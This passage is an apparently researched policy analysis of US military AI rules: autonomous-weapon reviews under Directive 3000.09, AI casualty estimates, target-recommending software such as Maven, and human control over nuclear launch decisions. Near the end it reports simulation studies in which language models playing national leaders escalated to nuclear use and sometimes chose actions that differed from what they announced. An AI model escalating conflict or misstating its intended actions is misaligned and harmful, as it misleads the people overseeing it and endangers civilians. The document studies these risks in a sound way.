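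In December 2025 Congress amended an existing law on AI in the intelligence community to require the head of every intelligence agency to designate a senior official as Chief AI Officer. The text, in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, gives that officer lead responsibility for overseeing and coordinating AI. A companion provision requires agency heads to track how well their AI performs, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness. Because the post was required by statute, it survived the framework's rescission in June 2026. The statute did not include the one-year limit on waivers, the three-day notices or the published count.

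## AI in the use of force and Directive 3000.09

One sentence in the framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 "and successor or related policies", so Chief AI Officers had no power to waive the rules for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive did not depend on NSM-25, so it remained in force when Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026.

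The framework did regulate one step that comes before many strikes, whatever weapon carries them out: estimating how many civilians the strike will harm.

### Estimating civilian casualties

Under the law of war, a commander may not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, so underestimating that harm can make an unlawful strike look lawful. The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to estimate casualties and collateral damage, or to identify whether noncombatants were present, before "kinetic action" (physical force, such as bombing) unless they met two conditions. They had to test the AI rigorously within its "well-defined uses" and throughout its life. Trained people responsible for the estimates also had to oversee them, "exercising appropriate levels of judgment and care".

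Suppose software counts the people in drone footage of a warehouse and predicts that a bomb would harm two civilians. If its developers had tested it only on daytime footage of open desert, the testing condition barred planners from relying on it over a city at night. The oversight condition required the analyst responsible for the estimate to know that the software can't detect people under a roof, and to allow for that.

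The White House took both of the clause's conditions almost word for word from the Department of Defense's AI ethics principles of February 2020. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest known text of Directive 3000.09, reproduces those principles. The framework turned them into a condition that no Chief AI Officer could waive and extended it to agencies outside the Pentagon. That extension mattered most for the CIA, which has used armed drones. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to the CIA, as Human Rights Watch (2023) objected.

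The clause, oddly, covered only "kinetic" action. An agency could have used an untested model to predict how many patients would die if a cyberattack cut a hospital's power, and only the general high-impact rules would have applied. When the framework ended in June 2026, the Pentagon kept its 2020 principles, which did not come from NSM-25 and never bound the CIA.

### How the directive sorts weapons

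Directive 3000.09 classifies a weapon by what it can do, and what its users intend it to do, after an operator activates it:

| Category | After activation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | It engages only the targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected | A homing missile that an operator fires at a chosen ship |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | It selects and engages targets itself, and an operator can stop it | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew watches |
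| Other autonomous | It selects and engages targets itself, and need not let an operator stop it | A drone that searches an area for enemy radars and attacks any it finds |

The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons broadly. These weapons may find, track and identify possible targets, rank selected targets, time the shot and steer themselves to the target, as long as the operator decides what they attack. The operator may also select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks. Selecting every tank of a given model does not count, because the directive's definition of a group excludes general classes or types of target.

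A weapon capable of acting autonomously can still be classed as semi-autonomous if its users intend to operate it that way. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) gives the example of the defense company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognize and track targets and coordinate in swarms, and could plausibly count as autonomous. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack, so in practice they operate as semi-autonomous weapons. An update to the operating manual could change that without any change to the drones. The directive addresses this problem by barring combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or of a certain kind, from using such a weapon more autonomously without the approval required for autonomous weapons.

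### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the standard concerns "how, when, where, and why" people use the weapon. A human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously, without a person approving each attack.

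A commander might, for example, send a drone to attack radars inside a ten-kilometer square for two hours, after checking that the area contains no civilian airport. The drone then picks and attacks radars without further human action, so nobody is in the loop when it attacks. The commander exercised judgment earlier, in choosing the weapon, the area and the time limit.

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. The controls must show trained operators what the weapon is doing and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Pentagon must also test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and check that any AI in it is robust.

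According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said in June 2026 that the department maintains in Directive 3000.09 that an operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such rule, and it defines autonomous weapons as those that need no further intervention by an operator. The official may have meant that a person always decides to deploy the weapon, but that is also true of landmines.

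A flexible standard makes sense because the right level of human judgment varies with the environment, as the United States told the United Nations in 2016. A crew defending a ship from missiles has seconds to react and few civilians nearby, while a patrol in a city may have minutes to react and thousands of civilians nearby. Human Rights Watch objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. It is right about the level. The directive does name senior officials to decide on some weapons, but it exempts many others from their review.

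### Who signs, and who can skip the signatures

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve it at both stages. The third approver is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

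The development review mainly covers designs and plans. Officials must verify that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, officials must verify that tests have shown that people can exercise judgment over the weapon and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior, and that lawyers have finished their review.

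A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what officials approved. This is probably the hardest requirement to apply to an AI-enabled weapon, because a routine software update can change the weapon's behavior in ways its developers did not expect.

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

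- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles and ships with crews, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming.

All three exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only weapons that target equipment, such as an incoming missile. An autonomous weapon that targets people needs both approvals unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives them. Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may request a waiver "in cases of urgent military need".

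A waiver under the directive exempts a weapon from the senior reviews, but not from the standard of human judgment or from the testing and legal review that other parts of the directive require. In that respect it is narrower than a waiver under the framework, which could remove human oversight. But a framework waiver expired within a year, while the directive sets no time limit on its waivers and does not define "urgent".

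Little is known about how the reviews work in practice. According to Human Rights Watch, a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review. The requirement may have discouraged the services from building autonomous weapons, or they may have kept every project within an exemption. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews under the new version, the Pentagon declined to discuss any particular weapon. The directive does not ban offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and the three officials could approve one without announcing it, although Tan reads the text to mean that the military does not currently authorize such weapons.

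### Software that recommends targets

A decision-support system, such as the military's Maven Smart System, recommends or ranks options for a human who decides. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes Maven as software built for intelligence and targeting. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record in March 2026, and in effect made it central to the Pentagon's effort to connect the services' sensors and weapons.

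Suppose Maven marks a truck in a satellite image as a probable missile launcher and ranks it near the top of a target list. An officer approves the strike, and an aircraft destroys the truck.

The directive probably did not cover Maven's part in this, because it excludes "systems that are not weapon systems" and Maven does not fire weapons. Its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes pointing out possible targets to operators, but only when a weapon system does this. Maven and the aircraft arguably form a weapon system together, but the strike would still be semi-autonomous because an officer selected the truck, so the system would not need senior review.

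The framework covered Maven as AI in a national security system, but recommending targets was not one of the seven activities it presumed to be high-impact. The closest was classifying an individual as a terrorist or "other national security threat" to inform decisions that could affect that person's safety. This would have covered software that nominated a particular militia leader for a strike, but not software that nominated a truck, even though the strike might kill the driver. For vehicles and buildings, high-impact status depended on whether the software's output was "a principal basis" for the decision to strike.

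The Pentagon could have argued that Maven's output was not a principal basis for the decision to strike, because the officer also sees the image, other intelligence, a lawyer's advice and an estimate of civilian casualties. Eric Hysen of Homeland Security had reasoned this way about the border surveillance towers, whose alerts agents review before anyone acts. The White House had also clearly thought about strikes, since it wrote the clause on casualty estimates, but it left target recommendations off the list of high-impact uses.

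However, the list was not exhaustive, and a decision could have more than one principal basis. Perhaps nobody would have looked at the truck if Maven had not marked it. The officer's other information may also depend on the software, for example if the lawyer's advice assumes that the truck is a launcher.

The speed of attacks strengthens this side of the argument. NOTUS writes that Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, which took place while the framework was still in force. That is an average of one attack every 86 seconds. If 50 teams, a number chosen only for illustration, had shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target, with no breaks. That is long enough to compare a truck with a recent image, but hardly long enough to redo the analysis that put it on the target list. Planners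 may have chosen many of the targets long before the war, in which case they had more time to analyze them.

On balance, the "principal basis" test should have covered target recommendations whenever the officer relied on the software's description of the target without examining the evidence behind it. Hysen's reasoning works for a camera that flags someone an agent can then go and see, but not for software that condenses thousands of images and reports that no one else will read. Outsiders could not tell which interpretation of the test the Pentagon used.

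Even if the Pentagon classed Maven as high-impact, its Chief AI Officer could have waived the practice on human oversight. The framework therefore required human oversight more firmly for estimates of bystander deaths than for the choice of target. An accurate estimate is little help when the target is wrong, as when US forces struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, reportedly because of outdated data. Since June 2026, neither the framework's practices nor the directive's reviews have applied to software that only recommends targets, although the law of war still binds the officers who use it.

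### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Three successive National Defense Authorization Acts (NDAAs), the annual defense policy laws, left the directive's content to the Pentagon but required it to disclose more to the congressional defense committees:

| Law | What the Pentagon must disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 NDAA | Any change to the directive, and the reasons | In a briefing within 30 days of the change |
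| Fiscal 2025 NDAA, section 1066 | Lethal autonomous weapons it has approved or deployed, including any with waivers | Every year through 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, section 1061 | The reason for each waiver, the weapon and the expected duration | In writing within 30 days of the waiver |

The first annual report was due by December 31, 2025, and had to include a comprehensive list of weapons, according to DefenseScoop (2024). *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* (AGORA) lets the Pentagon put details in a classified annex. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA) later broadened the reports to cover legal reviews. The committees should therefore know much more than the public about how the senior reviews have gone.

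Notices of waivers must be unclassified, again with an optional annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law does not require a second notice if a waiver lasts longer than the Pentagon predicted. They suggest requiring one, along with regular updates on waivers that have no end date.

Section 1061 also applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon can't avoid it by reissuing the document under another number. The Pentagon could, however, abolish the senior reviews, which would leave nothing to waive and no notices to send. The 2024 law would still require a briefing on that change, but only afterward. None of the three laws gives Congress a veto over a weapon or a waiver, and all of them have the same scope as the directive, which excludes software like Maven.

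### The rewrite due by September 2026

NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update the directive, and required annual reviews after that. Under Pentagon rules, each earlier version could have remained in effect for up to ten years. The update had to ensure that the Pentagon adopted AI deliberately and that its systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That phrase concerns who gives the orders, and NSPM-11 did not mention the directive's standard of human judgment.

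The previous rewrite of the directive changed little. It lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it. A Department of Defense official called the rewrite "a clarification, not a major change".

There was more reason to expect real changes in 2026. In January the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and this policy was later the subject of its dispute with Anthropic. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reads the policy as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

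A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with six questions about the update. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* first reported the letter. Gallego's most unusual concern was that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He also asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems, and requested answers by June 26. About a week after the letter, NOTUS reported that Hegseth had not replied.

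Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the existing text was written to adapt to new technology and that the military would put reliability first. Commanders have strong reasons not to field weapons that hit their own troops, but those reasons are weaker when the likely victims are foreign civilians.

Tan wanted tighter definitions rather than a new policy. In one of Tan's examples, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that a scout aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may pursue the tanks individually. The directive partly addresses this by requiring a weapon to stop or request instructions if it cannot finish within its commander's intended time and area. But it does not define when a scattered group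 is no longer the group the operator selected. Tan also asked the Pentagon to clarify how its categories apply to AI agents that plan and carry out many steps of an attack.

Bondar and Mande proposed a bigger change, which would count as an autonomous weapon any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". This would close a gap, because software that directs a thousand simple drones may make all the important decisions, leaving none to the drones. However, they want the United States to experiment with autonomy now to keep pace with Russia, and are not mainly asking for restraint.

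Their definition would also leave Maven's role in the truck example almost unchanged. As long as an officer approves each target, the software does not select and engage targets on its own, however little time the officer has. To cover such systems, the Pentagon would need a rule for software that recommends targets, with its own testing and review requirements.

Human Rights Watch wanted something that neither proposal offers. It called for bans on weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control" and on autonomous weapons that target people, in national law as well as in a treaty. It also disliked several changes made in 2023. Some of these criticisms are stronger than others:

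- The Pentagon deleted a reference to "loss of control" of a weapon to unauthorized parties. An official explained that "control" had caused confusion with "judgment". That is a weak reason for removing it from a passage about hackers, although other passages still require protection against tampering.
- The new text replaced "shall" with "will", which Human Rights Watch considered less binding. The Pentagon's style guide forbids "shall", so this probably means little.
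- Human Rights Watch feared that a new definition of "unintended engagement" would ignore harm to civilians near a lawful target. The full definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, which answers most of this concern.

### No new directive by December 2026

Searches of the web and news reports on December 6, 2026, three months after the deadline, found no new version of Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without releasing it, though it published both the 2012 and 2023 versions. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest known version, and its senior reviews, exemptions and waiver presumably still apply.

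The Pentagon may have moved faster on doctrine, the guidance officers use to plan and fight. *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), published by the Russian outlet Life.ru on June 26, 2026, summarizes a Bloomberg report based on internal documents. According to this summary, the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine and expected AI to play a larger role in future. The headline makes the stronger claim that the Pentagon "will entrust" the choice of targets to AI. This second-hand account, from a site that acknowledges Russian government funding, is weak evidence for the details, and it does not establish that the doctrine removed human approval.

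On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots. The command is due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The mission statement that Vincent quotes covers building drones quickly and cheaply, and does not mention human judgment.

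Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could let it develop weapons as well as use them. The 2023 directive mostly separates these jobs. The military services design and test weapons, while combatant commanders must use them as approved. Special Operations Command already does both, and the directive names it among the organizations with design and testing duties. An update to the directive would need to name the new command too. Otherwise, it would be unclear who must submit the command's weapons for senior review.

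## Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons

Directive 3000.09 lets a weapon choose its own targets once a commander has decided to deploy it. The White House framework set a stricter rule for nuclear weapons, prohibiting covered agencies from using AI to "remove a human 'in the loop'" from actions "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using them. That rule ended with the framework in June 2026, but the commitment behind it was older, and parts of that commitment remain in effect.

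### What the words covered

The clause required human involvement in the steps before and after a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. It did not need to specify who decides, because only the President can order the use of American nuclear weapons. "Informing" covered what the President learns about an attack and the possible responses, and "executing" covered the steps that turn an order into a launch. The clause also applied to decisions to "terminate" nuclear use, so people had to help carry out an order to cease fire.

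The framework did not define "in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* uses a Pentagon definition from 2012, under which a weapon requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". This definition covers launching a weapon but not assessing a warning, because an officer who judges whether a radar signal is a missile is not engaging a target. Baum and Laux's broader sense, in which the process cannot go forward without a person, covers both.

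Even on that reading, the clause was narrower than it sounds. It required only "a human," so an agency could have replaced nine of ten warning analysts with software. The word "remove" implies that a person was already there, so it is unclear whether the clause covered steps that machines already performed. The framework did not define "critical." Like the other eight bans, the clause applied only to what an agency did on purpose.

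The clause also did not stop a President or the President's staff from asking a chatbot for advice, because the Executive Office of the President was not a covered agency.

### From a warning to a launch

American satellites detect heat that could be the exhaust of rising missiles, and radars may later pick up the missiles themselves. Early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). No person approves each detection, so at this step there was arguably no human for an agency to remove. The clause therefore allowed AI to detect launches and distinguish them from wildfires or sunlight on clouds. It was unclear whether an agency could let the software discard a signal before anyone saw it. If the software discarded a real launch as a wildfire, officers later in the process would have had nothing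 to check.

Officers then assess whether the warning is real. The clause barred agencies from letting AI declare an attack and alert the President with no officer involved. It allowed them to have AI estimate the probability of an attack and an officer confirm the estimate, but it did not specify what the officer had to do to confirm it. An officer who examined the satellite and radar data separately would be in the loop, but on a literal reading, so would one who saw "97 percent" on a screen and pressed a button.

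Next, military commanders brief the President on the options. An AI system could not have been the only briefer, but it could have drafted the options, ranked them or predicted the enemy's response. The commander who presented the list would have counted as the human in the loop, even if software had left out the most cautious option. Planners also choose many targets years before any crisis. This work probably did not count as an action "critical to informing" a particular decision, so the clause may not have covered AI used in peacetime nuclear targeting.

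Courts and generals would probably read the clause as covering an AI system that itself gave the order to use nuclear weapons, even though that would not literally be a decision "by the President". A harder case is a President who decides in advance that missiles should launch automatically if sensors detect nuclear explosions in American cities. That would be a presidential decision, but building the system would have violated the clause because no person would take part in executing the order.

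Finally, officers verify that the order is authentic and send it to crews, who launch the weapons. The clause barred agencies from replacing those crews with software that fires when a valid message arrives. It allowed AI to route messages or monitor a missile's condition, and it did not require anyone to steer a missile in flight, which computers have done for decades. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so the protection for orders to "terminate" mattered mainly for bombers and weapons still on the ground or at sea.

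The clause was therefore clearest about launching nuclear weapons and vaguest about warning of an attack. Few people in the US military want software to launch the weapons, but the pressure to use AI tends to be greater in warning and planning, which involve large amounts of data and very little time.

### Where the wording came from

The language predates the framework by more than two years. In its defense AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. The next month, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They submitted the paper to a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)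 and described the policy as "long-standing".

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, published in October 2022, replaced "human control and involvement" with a human "in the loop". The framework reused most of the review's wording on this but weakened it. The Pentagon had promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" and for "all" critical actions, and the framework dropped both phrases. The Pentagon would also break its promise if the person was missing for any reason, while the framework only barred agencies from removing the person on purpose.

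The United States tried to get other countries to adopt the rule, with mixed results. In February 2023, the State Department presented a political declaration on military AI at a conference in The Hague. According to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, the declaration included the three governments' sentence on nuclear weapons almost unchanged. The final version that November, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), does not mention nuclear weapons.

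The drafters dropped the sentence. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, urged the United States to "push for consensus on the nuclear norms" that had been removed. This suggests that some governments would not sign with the sentence included, although the article does not name any. The remaining text is more general. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the declaration asks senior officials to oversee "high-consequence applications" of military AI, which would presumably include nuclear ones, but is not legally binding. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration.

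The framework required military uses of AI to adhere to the November declaration. That declaration contained no specific rule on nuclear weapons, so the framework's separate ban added one.

American officials kept seeking a commitment to human control from China and Russia. Paul Dean of the State Department said they would "welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. In September 2024, a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that revived the wording about informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. Fortune (2024) reported that nearly 100 countries took part but China did not sign.

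Two months later, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), the National Security Adviser called this the first such statement by the two countries. China's summary included the same point, according to a news report in Dawn.

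The agreement with Xi covered less than the framework because it concerned only "the decision" to use nuclear weapons. A government could therefore comply while letting AI write the warning, choose the options and, arguably, carry out the order. China rejected the broader Seoul document, possibly for unrelated reasons, but accepted this narrower wording.

### What Congress put into law

Biden signed the fiscal 2025 NDAA on December 23, 2024, two months after NSM-25. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* states it is US policy that AI use "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists these safeguards as the functioning of weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

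Section 1638 protects human control over the launch but contains no equivalent of the word "informing". In the section's opening statement, Congress encouraged the use of AI to inform decisions, describing it as an opportunity to make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient. It also called for "particular care" so that AI does not expose strategic systems to compromise.

The provision says that AI "should not compromise" the principle of human control, but it sets no penalty, test or reporting duty and doesn't expressly prohibit anything. Because it is a statute, a president cannot rescind it alone. Encode, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, overstates its strength. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* credits it with "ensuring that final authorization" stays under human control. It also calls the provision the country's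 first policy on AI in nuclear command and control, although the Pentagon had already promised to maintain human control in 2022.

| Text | Human role it protected | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper by France, Britain and the United States, July 2022 | Informing and executing the decision | Political commitment |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Informing and executing | Pentagon policy |
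| Draft Political Declaration, February 2023 | Informing and executing | Voluntary guidelines |
| Final Political Declaration, November 2023 | No specific nuclear rule | Voluntary guidelines |
| The framework, October 2024 | Informing and executing, against deliberate removal | Presidential guidance binding on agencies |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision itself | Political commitment |
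| Section 1638, December 2024 | Executing | Statement of policy in a statute |

### How a human in the loop can still be misled

Early on June 3, 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then more. Bomber crews went to their planes and started the engines. Officers telephoned the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US–Canadian warning center, whose satellites and radars showed no launches. The warning system constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and a faulty computer chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

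People were in the loop throughout, but for several minutes their display showed false information. They avoided disaster because they could check the display against sensors that did not depend on the same chip. If an AI system had instead combined all the sensor data into a single wrong judgment and sent it to both headquarters, the officers in Nebraska would have heard the same wrong judgment when they telephoned NORAD.

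The main objection to relying on a human in the loop is that AI may shape the human's decision. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, calls the principle necessary but "clearly insufficient". Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, fears that a President with minutes to act might receive a menu of targets devised by algorithms, and that stressed officials would trust the computer over their own judgment. He also cites Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who warns that merging many data sources into one picture "may create false confidence".

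A language model could make such errors harder to spot than the chip did. The chip's output looked odd, with the number of missiles changing for no apparent reason, whereas a model can attach a fluent explanation to a wrong conclusion. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation worries that an AI warning system could draw "false conclusions that appear accurate". Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that current systems could also overwhelm leaders with information and speed up escalation. The extra information would not help much if the President had no time to work out which parts of it were wrong.

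The framework's minimum practices for high-impact AI partly addressed the risk that a person would miss an AI's mistake, since they would almost certainly have covered AI that officers relied on to assess a nuclear attack. But those practices could be waived, while the nuclear clause could not, so the framework guaranteed that a person would be involved more firmly than it guaranteed that the person could detect a mistake. A better clause would have required at least one assessment that did not depend on the AI.

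### Whether AI could give the President more time

There is still a serious case for using AI in nuclear warning systems. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. Agahi notes that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. A fairly simple program might have caught the 1980 error in seconds by checking the number on the display against sensor data, so that bomber crews never needed to start their engines.

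The other attraction of AI is that it could give the President more time to decide. The President could have about ten minutes between the first warning and the first explosions, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review*. If, for illustration, assessing the warning took four of those minutes and briefing the President took three, three would be left for the decision. If AI cut the assessment to one minute, the President would have six.

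The minutes that software saves would give the President more time to decide only if the military left them free for that purpose. The military might instead use them for a longer briefing, or design plans that assume a faster decision. An adversary that expected a faster American response might also speed up its own. The gain in time therefore depends on procedures at least as much as on software.

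It is also very hard to show that AI would improve warning of a nuclear attack. No country has launched a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have no real example to train or test a system on. They can use missile tests, space launches and simulations instead. These are good for measuring how often the system raises a false alarm in peacetime, but much less useful for predicting how it would perform against an enemy trying to deceive it.

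Presidents would have far more time to decide if they did not launch before incoming missiles land. The Department of Defense stated in 2022 that American forces could withstand an initial attack and did not rely on launching under attack, although they kept that option. The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed the first point but objected that the forces remained set up for a decision within minutes. Kimball wants nuclear states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. If the President can safely wait an hour, a misleading AI warning is much less dangerous, and saving three minutes on the assessment hardly matters.

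### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, tested how language models make decisions about using nuclear weapons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

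At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model surrendered or gave in completely, even when losing, and threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline. This is worrying because a real nuclear crisis is likely to have a deadline.

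*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found escalation in older models too. It tested five models in simulations of eight countries, with the same model running every country in a given simulation. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, though nuclear strikes were rare. The base version of GPT-4, which had no safety training, was the most erratic.

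The two results are not directly comparable because Payne's models started in a nuclear crisis, while Rivera and colleagues gave theirs a broad set of diplomatic and military actions and, in some runs, no initial conflict. The difference in how often the models used nuclear weapons may therefore be due more to the games than to the models.

Neither study shows how likely a real nuclear war is. No real lives are at stake when a model plays a game, and the model may imitate the fiction and strategy texts in its training data, where crises often escalate. Payne's games also had no human players, so the 95 percent figure can't show that AI is more aggressive than people would be under the same rules. The same three models played all 21 games, which is a small number, and developers have since released newer models.

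A bigger limitation for judging the framework's clause is that the models in both studies acted as the leaders, and the clause already barred agencies from building such systems. The studies are a good reason to keep such a ban and to distrust a model's advice in a crisis, but they do not measure what happens when a model advises a human. A more useful experiment would give experienced officers a simulated false alarm, provide half of them with an AI assessment, and compare how many in each group recommended a launch.

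### What still stands after June 2026

The public text of NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), does not mention nuclear weapons, but it requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. This standard does not require a human in the loop, because supervision by a person who can step in would meet it.

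NSPM-11 also provided for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", due by September 3, 2026. The annex may well contain a nuclear rule, possibly stricter than the framework's. But a secret rule can't reassure other governments, and the old commitment was valuable partly because the United States could ask China and Russia to match it.

The clearest public statement since Trump's return came about a month before NSPM-11. The Arms Control Association notes that the administration, in a national report for the 2026 NPT conference, promised to keep a person in the loop "in all cases", both in informing the President's nuclear decisions and in carrying them out. The promise restored "in all cases", which the framework had left out, and did not mention intent. It also dropped the words "actions critical to", which could make it broader or merely vaguer. The administration has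 not publicly withdrawn the promise, which is good evidence that NSPM-11's silence on the subject was not a decision to let AI launch weapons. However, the promise appears in a diplomatic report, which has none of the mechanisms that the framework used to bind agencies.

Russia told the same conference that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. In a November 2025 white paper, China called for people to bear "ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons to remain under human control. None of these governments has explained publicly how it checks that its own systems comply. Kimball reports that the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states in December 2025 to publish policies that would put human control into practice, and that the major nuclear powers have held no sustained talks on how to do it.

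Meanwhile, the US military is using more AI to inform decision-makers. In the month Biden signed NSM-25, the head of Strategic Command, which now runs US nuclear forces, said that advanced AI would provide "decision advantage". In March 2026, his successor, Richard Correll, told a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help it interpret "vast data streams". In the passage Kimball quotes, Correll does not specify whether those streams include attack warnings.

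The status of the Pentagon's 2022 promise is uncertain. The department's policy chief has said there will be no new Nuclear Posture Review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, so no later review has replaced it. But the Pentagon is planning new guidance on using nuclear weapons that puts more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes, as the Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August. That guidance could repeat the promise or omit it. Adding options for limited strikes would also give a President more to compare in the same few minutes, which would make software that ranks them more tempting.

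CNAS's *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023) warned that such commitments depend on time and circumstance. The launch decision is the best protected against such changes. Section 1638 remains law, and the Senate's draft of the next NDAA would go further by prohibiting AI from deciding to launch. The military's two-person rule, which keeps any individual from having sole access to a nuclear weapon, is decades older than the framework. The public protection for the warnings and advice that reach the President now consists of policy statements that an administration can change without asking Congress.

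## Evidence on whether human review catches AI errors

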